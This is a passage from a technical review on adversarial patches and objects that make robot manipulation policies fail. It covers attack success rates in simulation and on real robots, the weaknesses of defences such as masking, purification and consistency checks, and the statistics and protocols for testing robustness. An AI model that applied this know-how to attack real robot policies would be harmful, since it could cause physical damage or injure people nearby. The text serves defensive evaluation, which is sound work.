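Seen from straight ahead, the flat patch and the solid object were about equally effective attacks. At steep angles, the solid object drew the gripper about three times as often as the patch. Tests that use only flat patches with a wrist camera may therefore overstate how well a defence works.

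Attracting the gripper to an object also keeps the object in the camera's view. When Lee and colleagues designed objects only to cause wrong movements, the task failed in 15 per cent of simulated rollouts, compared with 82 per cent for objects that attracted the gripper. With the objects designed only to cause wrong movements, the policy usually recovered once the camera had turned away.

In the real trials, patterned cubes and cylinders stood in front of a Fetch robot in two scenes. The target was a soup can in scene A and a cube-shaped object in scene B. A reach counted as successful if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the target and was closer to it than to anything else. Each row of the table covers 30 trials, and the figures are percentages.

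| Scene | Adversarial object | Drawn to it, simulation | Drawn to it, robot | Failed, simulation | Failed, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cube | 72 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| A | Cylinder | 76 | 73 | 85 | 77 |
| B | Cube | 73 | 50 | 83 | 60 |
| B | Cylinder | 75 | 53 | 85 | 63 |

The failure rate fell from 83 per cent in simulation to 68 per cent on the robot, a difference too large to be chance over 120 trials. Lee and colleagues attribute it to lighting, shadows and print quality. In simulation, the results were nearly the same in both scenes. On the robot, the attack seemed weaker in scene B, but that difference could be chance. The table gives no failure rate for the real robot without an adversarial object, so the rates at which objects drew the gripper are safer evidence.

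An attack that works two times in three is still serious. The attackers varied the lighting in simulation while designing the patterns, to prepare for the move to a real robot. An operator therefore can't rely on the difference between simulation and reality for protection.

The study also provides evidence about attackers who don't know which encoder the policy uses. In simulation, objects designed against ResNet-18 caused 81 per cent of rollouts to fail. They still caused 70 per cent to fail when the policy used VGG16 or Inception-v3, two quite different encoders.

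### What changes between simulator and robot

Printing mostly weakens the attack. If the darkest ink reflects 5 per cent of the light and the paper 85 per cent, the pattern keeps only four-fifths of its digital contrast, and a printer can't reproduce some strong colours. But printing may also weaken a defence trained on digital patches, because the faded pattern differs from the patches it was trained on. If the print is blurred, the pattern is also smoother, and in tests by Lin and colleagues a purifier left most of a smooth perturbation in place.

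Steady dim or bright light did little to stop the attack by Lee and colleagues. In scene A, the attack made the real robot fail in 67 to 70 per cent of trials in dim light and 73 per cent in bright light. Only rapidly changing light from a monitor lowered the failure rate substantially, to 50 per cent, but it would be an awkward defence because it could also confuse the policy when there is no attack.

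Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which could undermine a defence that relies on masking the patch. A large white patch can make the camera darken the rest of the image too. The certificate of Lu and colleagues assumes that a mask over the patch removes all of the attacker's influence, so its guarantee no longer strictly applies when the patch changes the exposure. The patch's shadow or its reflection in a shiny can would also violate this assumption. Locking the exposure would solve only the first of these problems, and would leave the policy with darker images in the evening.

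In simulation, Wang, Han and colleagues found that compressing the patched images lowered OpenVLA's failure rate only from 81.0 to 79.2 per cent. Blurring the images instead lowered it to 80.2 per cent. Because compression discards fine detail, it could do more against a faint change to the whole image, but only if the attacker inserts the change before the camera compresses the image.

A moving viewpoint weakens flat patches, and a second camera can weaken them further. In simulation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA-OFT on the long LIBERO tasks with separate patches for the main and wrist cameras. The policy completed 68.4 per cent of rollouts with a patch in the main camera's view only, 48.2 per cent with one in the wrist camera's view only, and 10.0 per cent with patches in both. Software can keep a patch in both views throughout, but a printed patch on a real table may leave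 the wrist camera's view whenever the arm turns.

The same movement can also defeat a defence. When a wrist camera moves from 60 to 15 centimetres away from a patch, the patch becomes four times as wide in the image, so one that covered 5 per cent of the image now covers 80 per cent. A patch remover designed for small patches would fail at about the moment the gripper closes, and any mask that covered the patch would also hide most of the scene.

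The arm may hide part of a patch, which weakens the attack. When other things covered 40 to 70 per cent of the adversarial object in scene A, the real robot failed in 57 per cent of trials, compared with 73 to 77 per cent in the main trials. But a patch close to the arm is harder for the consistency check to detect. The check also depends on the camera's position, which is known exactly in a simulator but has to be measured on a real robot.

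Contact with objects changes the consequences of an error more than it changes the attack itself. Simulators calculate friction and collisions with simplified rules, which may make those consequences more or less severe than in reality. A real can may roll off the table after a light knock, and a defence that repairs the next image can't undo that. But soft gripper fingers may let a real grasp succeed despite an error that would make a simulated one fail. None of these studies separates the effect of contact from that of other factors.

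Computation delays weaken live attacks and most defences, but a printed patch needs no computation once it is in place. A simulator that pauses while the attack or defence computes therefore makes slow defences look more effective against printed patches than they would be on a real robot. The consistency check evidently ran fast enough for the WidowX arm to complete most of its trials under attack.

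### Why ordinary success does not predict the worst case

Even if a policy's success rates in the simulator and on the robot agree, attack tests in the simulator may still be unreliable. Ordinary success depends on how the policy responds to typical images, while an attack depends on how it responds to a few very unusual ones.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a defence trained in simulation has made the policy completely insensitive to small pixel changes in simulated images. On real images, each of the $n$ pixel values still has a tiny influence $e_i$ on the gripper's planned position. These influences all have the same size $e$, but some push the gripper to the left and others to the right. Changing the pixels by $\delta_i$ then moves the plan by

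$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i\,\delta_i$$

If ordinary variation changes each of the image's $n$ values by $b$, up or down at random, most of the terms cancel and the typical movement is $e\,b\sqrt{n}$. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all the terms add up, which gives $e\,b\,n$. For an 84 by 84 colour image, that is 145 times as far. If ordinary variation moves the gripper by an unnoticeable 0.2 millimetres, the attack moves it by 29 millimetres, enough to miss a can. The simulator would have predicted no movement in either case.

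A patch covering 5 per cent of the image covers only about 1,100 values, but it can change each one by much more than ordinary variation does. If ordinary variation is 0.03 per value and the patch changes each value by 0.5, the patch moves the gripper by about 25 millimetres. These figures only illustrate how the effect grows, because real encoders respond in more complicated ways and a printed pattern gives the attacker less control over each pixel.

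Printing a patch from the simulator would not expose this weakness. The search for the patch follows the policy's response to simulated images, and in this example there is none. The printed patch might do little harm on the robot, and the defence would appear to have passed a physical test. An attacker with a copy of the policy and some recorded camera images from the real robot could compute a patch from those images without using the simulator.

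The search can also mislead in the other direction, because it picks the pattern that does the most damage in the simulator, and that pattern may exploit something that exists only there, such as perfectly sharp edges or the absence of camera noise. Such a patch does less damage when printed, which may explain part of the drop that Lee and colleagues measured. The success rate under a patch designed in simulation is therefore an upper limit on the robot's success rate against the best printed attack, and the simulator can't show how far below that limit the true rate lies.

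## How could robustness be measured on real robots at a bearable cost?

A careful test of one defence on one robot arm would take about 900 trials, or 30 hours of robot time at two minutes per trial. A laboratory can manage that only if it searches for a strong attack mostly on recorded images and uses the robot just to confirm the result. Several methods can get more information from each robot trial or replace some of the trials. The papers cited below tested these methods on ordinary variation, such as new objects and changed lighting, not against an attacker.

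### What 20 trials can show

Wang and colleagues ran 20 trials per condition when they tested the consistency check on the WidowX arm. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a given number of successes. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

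| Condition | Successes in 20 trials | 95% interval (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19 | 76 to 99 |
| Patch | 5 | 11 to 47 |
| Patch and defence | 16 | 58 to 92 |

The defence clearly helps, raising the success rate by between 24 and 73 percentage points according to a similar interval for the difference between two rates. It is unclear whether the defence restores normal performance, because the true success rate with the patch and the defence could be anywhere from 37 points below the normal rate to slightly above it. If the two rates were equal, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about one time in three.

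Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many trials. Wang, Han and colleagues ran 50 trials per condition in their test of a printed patch, and the 12 per cent success rate they measured under attack still has an interval from 6 to 24 per cent.

The number of trials needed to tell two true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart is roughly

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\ \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

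for each condition. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false finding at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The table converts this into robot time, assuming that a trial takes two minutes, including resetting the scene and recording the result.

| True success rates (per cent) | Trials per condition | Robot hours for both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 80 | 36 | 2.4 |
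| 80 and 95 | 73 | 4.9 |
| 80 and 90 | 197 | 13 |
| 85 and 90 | 683 | 46 |

Confirming a large effect therefore takes few trials. If a patch makes all 20 trials fail, the true success rate is probably below 16 per cent, and there is little reason to continue. Many more trials are needed to measure small effects, including the harm a defence does when there is no attack.

To show that a defence doesn't lower the robot's success rate too much, the tester has to choose a tolerable loss in advance and show that the true loss is smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial would usually miss a real one. If the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time with and without the defence, ruling out a loss of 10 percentage points takes about 140 trials per condition.

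### Average success and the worst attack

Even thousands of trials would measure only the average success rate under the attacks that somebody tried. Robustness concerns the attack that does the most damage:

$$R=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[Y(x,a)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, $x$ is the starting position and everything else that varies between trials, and $Y$ is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it fails. More trials with the same patch give a better estimate of the success rate for that patch, but no information about untested patches. The lowest success rate in any test is therefore an upper limit on $R$, apart from statistical error.

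Using the real robot to search for the worst patch quickly becomes too slow. Trying 50 patches 20 times each takes 1,000 trials, or 33 hours, while a search in software can evaluate thousands of patches. The extra collisions would also wear out the robot.

As in simulation, picking the worst of many attacks exaggerates its effect. If the robot's true success rate were 50 per cent under all 50 patches, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 25 per cent after 20 trials per patch. The tester would therefore have to run fresh trials with the worst-looking patch to measure its real effect.

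An attack team with a copy of the policy can search for adversarial patches without running the robot, using images that the robot's own cameras recorded. The team then prints only the few most promising patches and runs robot trials to choose the best one and measure its effect. Searching on recorded images also avoids the blind spots of a simulator.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

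Many comparisons need fewer trials than planned, but checking the results after every trial and stopping when they look significant makes a false finding more likely, because each check is another chance of one. With an ordinary 5 per cent test, checking at five evenly spaced points raises the risk to about 14 per cent.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials, one from each policy. The tester first sets the maximum number of pairs, $N_{\max}$, and the acceptable risk of a false finding, $\alpha$. The allowed risk grows by $\alpha/N_{\max}$ with each pair, which is 0.1 per cent when $N_{\max}$ is 50 and $\alpha$ is 5 per cent. Before the trials begin, a computer works out which success counts would justify stopping after each pair. It includes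 as many counts as it can while keeping the risk within the allowance, whatever success rate the two policies share. If the counts never justify stopping, the test ends without a decision.

The table shows results from real robots. All the policies except OpenVLA generate their actions by diffusion.

| Comparison | Measured success (per cent) | Trials per condition before a decision |
|---|---|---|
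| Folding a towel, early and late stage of training | 56 and 92 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28 and 80 | 8 to 13 |
| Octo, more and fewer irrelevant objects | 59 and 68 | Undecided after 100 |
| Octo and OpenVLA | 68 and 76 | Undecided after 100 |

The ranges in the first two rows come from varying $N_{\max}$ from 50 to 500. Setting a high limit therefore adds few trials when the difference is large. For the last two comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would require a limit of 500 trials per condition.

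The 52-point gap in the second row is close to the 55 points that the consistency check gained on the WidowX arm. With STEP, about ten trials per condition might well have been enough to confirm that gain. The other ten could then have been used to test whether performance was back to normal, which is harder to establish.

The guarantee assumes that all trials in a condition are independent and come from the same distribution. An attacker who adjusts the patch after watching each trial would break this assumption, so the patch has to stay fixed during the test. STEP also gives a decision rather than a precise estimate of the difference. Stopping when the difference looks large tends to exaggerate it, so a tester who needs to know its size should run a fixed number of trials.

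### Keeping chance and expectation out of the result

If the defended robot always runs in the morning, when the light is better, statistics can't separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the light. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the LBM team at Toyota Research Institute (2025), describes a procedure that deals with this problem. In 1,800 real trials on two-armed robots, the team compared diffusion policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task.

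The researchers grouped the trials into bundles. Within a bundle, every policy started from the same arrangement of objects, and a computer randomised the order in which the policies ran, so that changes in lighting, such as a passing cloud, would not systematically affect any of them. To reset the scene, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid image of the desired arrangement. The operator did not know which policy was running. Each policy made 50 rollouts per task and condition.

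Operators also make mistakes when they record results. Other members of the team reviewed about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 per cent of those. In a trial with 20 rollouts per condition, that rate would mean about one error in every two conditions.

A patch on the table makes blinding harder because the operator can see it, but the operator need not know whether the defence is running or whether the printed pattern is adversarial or harmless. A slow defence could make the arm hesitate, which would tip off the operator that it is running, so a second person should judge success from a video of the final scene.

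An attack test also needs easier tasks than the Toyota team used. The team aimed for success rates around 50 per cent, where improvements and declines are equally easy to see. An attack can only take away successes the policy would otherwise have had, so a test of a defence needs a task that the policy nearly always completes when it is not under attack.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

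A simulator can run thousands of rollouts cheaply, but its success rate may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the error from a small number of situations that they test both ways. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f_i\right)$$

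The first term is the average score in $N$ simulated situations. The second term measures how far the simulator is off, by comparing the real score $Y_i$ with the simulated score $f_i$ for the same situation. If the average simulated score is 70 per cent and the real robot scores 12 points lower on average than in simulation in the paired situations, the estimate is 58 per cent. The paired situations are drawn at random, so the correction removes the simulator's average error, however large it is.

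How many real trials this saves depends on whether the simulator predicts which situations are hard. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount and have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)=2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The correction is less noisy than the real scores alone only when $\rho$, the correlation between simulated and real scores, is above 0.5. A simulator that is always 30 points too optimistic can still meet this condition, because a constant offset doesn't change the correlation. Matching the real average doesn't guarantee that a simulator will meet it.

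Badithela and colleagues tested this method on a real arm with a diffusion policy that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. They had it pick up about 120 other objects. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and the method saved over a quarter of the real evaluations. For a version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over a fifth. When they left out the starting position where π0 performed worst, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped.

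These savings took considerable preparation. The team built 3D models of the objects and matched the cameras. For every real starting position, they ran the diffusion policy in simulation from 20 slightly different positions. Each of the 60 paired evaluations for that policy averaged five real rollouts, so the estimate used 300 real rollouts.

Results also differ between simulators, which is a good reason to insist on paired trials. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports that the same copy of GR00T N1.6 was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another.

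The method could work with a fixed printed patch if the simulator included the same patch. The correction would then account for an attack that is weaker in print, as Lee and colleagues' adversarial objects were. Badithela and colleagues did not test this, and the correlation could be much lower under attack than in normal operation, because a patch's effect may depend on small details of the image. The estimate would also apply only to the patch used in the trials, not to the worst possible one.

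### Predicting failures from edited images

Another way to save robot time is to estimate how unusual a changed scene would be for the policy. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to edit photographs from normal operation, for example to turn the lighting blue or add a person beside the table. A second model discards edits that don't match the editing instruction.

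The method then measures how far the policy's features for each edited image lie from the most similar ones in the training data, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The predicted success rate for a changed condition is simply the share of images that it does not flag:

$$\hat R=1-\frac{\text{edited images with distance above }\tau}{\text{all edited images}}$$

Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ using normal images. If the policy normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, they choose the value that flags about 35 per cent of those images.

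Over 500 real trials of two diffusion policies in twelve changed conditions tested the predictions. The average error was 10 percentage points for a policy that combined diffusion with conventional motion planning and 19 points for an ordinary diffusion policy. The method also ranked the conditions fairly accurately. In one case, it correctly predicted that changing the height of the table by a few centimetres would matter more than having a person stand nearby. The height change cut success from about 65 to 10 per cent, while the person made little difference.

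An error of 19 points is too large to judge whether a defence lowers success by 5 or 10 points. But the method needs no robot time for each new condition, so it could help a tester decide which lighting and backgrounds to include when measuring false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues also used it to choose where to collect more demonstrations. Collecting about an hour of new data in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance multiplied success rates there by two to seven.

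These edits were natural changes that nobody optimised against the policy, although "red teaming" usually means acting as an adversary. An attacker could look for a pattern that changes the action while keeping the features close to familiar ones, which would make the prediction too optimistic. The edits also differ between the overhead and wrist cameras, so a new object may have a different shape in each view. A policy might react to that mismatch, which would never occur with a real object.

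### World models as test beds

A video world model predicts what the cameras will show after the robot makes a given movement. A policy can therefore act inside the predicted video without anyone building a simulator for the scene. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds such models useful for ranking policies, although the predicted success rates don't always match the real ones.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views at once. They compared its predictions for eight versions of a VLA with more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks. The video model ranked the versions well but predicted success rates that were too low. It also correctly ranked four kinds of change by how much they hurt the best version's performance, with unfamiliar objects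 hurting it most and added toys least.

Agreement can be even closer when the policy doesn't have to react to the generated images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six general-purpose policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions. Its world model received the first image and the sequence of actions and predicted what would follow. This tests whether the model correctly predicts the results of actions, but an attack acts earlier, by changing which action the policy chooses.

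World models are particularly poor at predicting sudden failures. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes where a small difference, such as a slightly moved basket, lowered a policy's success rate. They ran the same policies inside seven world models. In 95.2 per cent of the cases from one simulated benchmark, the world model understated the change in success. An adversarial patch is also a small change to the scene that causes a sharp drop in success, so a world model might well make a vulnerable policy look robust.

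Fine patterns are probably another problem, because Veo compresses images before it predicts the next ones, and compression can alter the details that make a patch work. The world model itself can also fail. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for ordinary inputs that make a world model's predictions wrong, and cites other work that attacks such models deliberately. Searching in a world model for the most harmful patch could therefore produce one that spoils the predicted video but has no effect on the real robot.

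The Gemini team deliberately looked for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as an instruction to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe, and let the policy act in the predicted video. Some of the unsafe behaviour also occurred when they rebuilt the scenes with a real robot. Of these methods, this one is the closest to a worst-case search, but the team looked for situations the policy misunderstands, not images calculated to mislead it.

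### Sharing robots between laboratories

Results from one arm in one room may depend on that room. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads its trials over seven institutions that own the same type of robot. An evaluator sets up any scene and task, runs two unidentified policies one after the other from the same starting position, and records which one they preferred and a progress score for each. A statistical model combines the preferences into a ranking and accounts for differences in task difficulty.

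For comparison, the evaluators also ran all seven policies on each of the 612 tasks, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. About 100 paired comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and the ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks.

This arrangement has two advantages for testing defences. First, laboratories could print the same patch and try it under seven sets of lights, tables and camera positions, which would show whether an attack or a defence works only in the room where it was developed. Second, the policies run on their owners' servers and exchange images and actions with the robot over the internet, so a defended policy could take part without new equipment at the other sites. A defence that needs an exactly calibrated camera would be harder to include, because evaluators move the cameras.

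RoboArena in its present form is less suitable for measuring the effect of a patch. Atreya and colleagues say that varying one condition at a time is difficult with RoboArena, and its ranking of policies doesn't give their success rates. They also haven't studied evaluators who deliberately submit false results. New policies must first pass a safety check, in which a trained evaluator stands ready to stop the robot. A policy that passes may still move the robot dangerously when a patch is on the table, so each combination of policy and patch would need its own check.

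### A protocol for one defence on one arm

Safety rules are unlikely to provide a test. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks call for it, but it does not specify a test procedure. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. Neither appears to require a trial with adversarial images, although a manufacturer should confirm this with the body that certifies its robots.

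The following proposed protocol is for a diffusion policy that moves a can between two bins and has a defence against adversarial patches. The numbers would change with the task and the size of the effects that matter.

The testers first write down the threat model. The attacker has copies of the policy and the defence and may place one flat printed sheet, at most 10 centimetres square, anywhere on the table. The attacker wants the robot to fail, no matter how, but can't alter the image data, touch the robot or cover the can. The testers also write down the number of trials and the definition of success, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

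A separate team then prepares the attacks, using images recorded by this robot. It designs some patches against the policy alone and others against the policy and the defence together. The testers print the four most promising patches of each kind and try each one ten times, which takes 80 trials. Ten trials are too few to rank patches of similar strength, but they should be enough to identify one that is much more harmful than the rest. The testers then use the strongest patch of each kind in the main test, without changing it further.

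| What is added to the normal scene | Trials without defence | Trials with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless printed patches | 50 | 50 |
| Patch designed against the policy alone | 50 | 50 |
| Patch designed against the policy and the defence | – | 100 |
| Different light, new objects or a slightly moved camera | 50 | 50 |

Including the 80 preliminary trials, the total is 880 trials, which take about 29 hours. Almost half of that time is spent showing that the defence does little harm in normal use. If the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time both with and without the defence, 200 trials per condition would be enough to show that the two success rates differ by at most about 6 percentage points. A sequential test could end the normal-use trials early if the defence does obvious harm, but a harmless defence needs all 400.

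The harmless patches should match the adversarial ones in size, colours and position. They could be made, for instance, by scrambling the pieces of the adversarial pattern. If the undefended policy fails no more often with the adversarial patch than with the harmless ones, the attack is too weak and the test can't show whether the defence works. The testers should then ask the attack team for a stronger attack before spending more time on the robot.

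The testers group trials that share a starting position and run them in random order. A computer switches the defence on and off. The printed sheets are labelled only with numbers, and someone who is not at the robot keeps the key to those numbers. A second person judges a quarter of the rollouts from video. The testers also record alarms, contact forces and every time a limit stops the arm.

If the defended robot completes 80 of the 100 rollouts under the patch designed against it, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate runs from 71 to 87 per cent. A better attack team might find a patch that lowers the rate further, so researchers should report how long their team searched and what it tried. If the simpler patch reduces the success rate more, they should report that lower rate.

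Testers have to assume that the defence will fail while the arm is moving. Nobody should be within reach, and the limits on speed, force and working area should rely on the joint and force sensors, not the cameras. An operator outside the working area holds an emergency stop. The first few rollouts with each new patch run at reduced speed with light, soft objects. They don't count towards the result because a slower arm gives both the policy and the defence more time to correct an error. It would be sensible to halt the trials and inspect the arm after three force-limit stops in a row.
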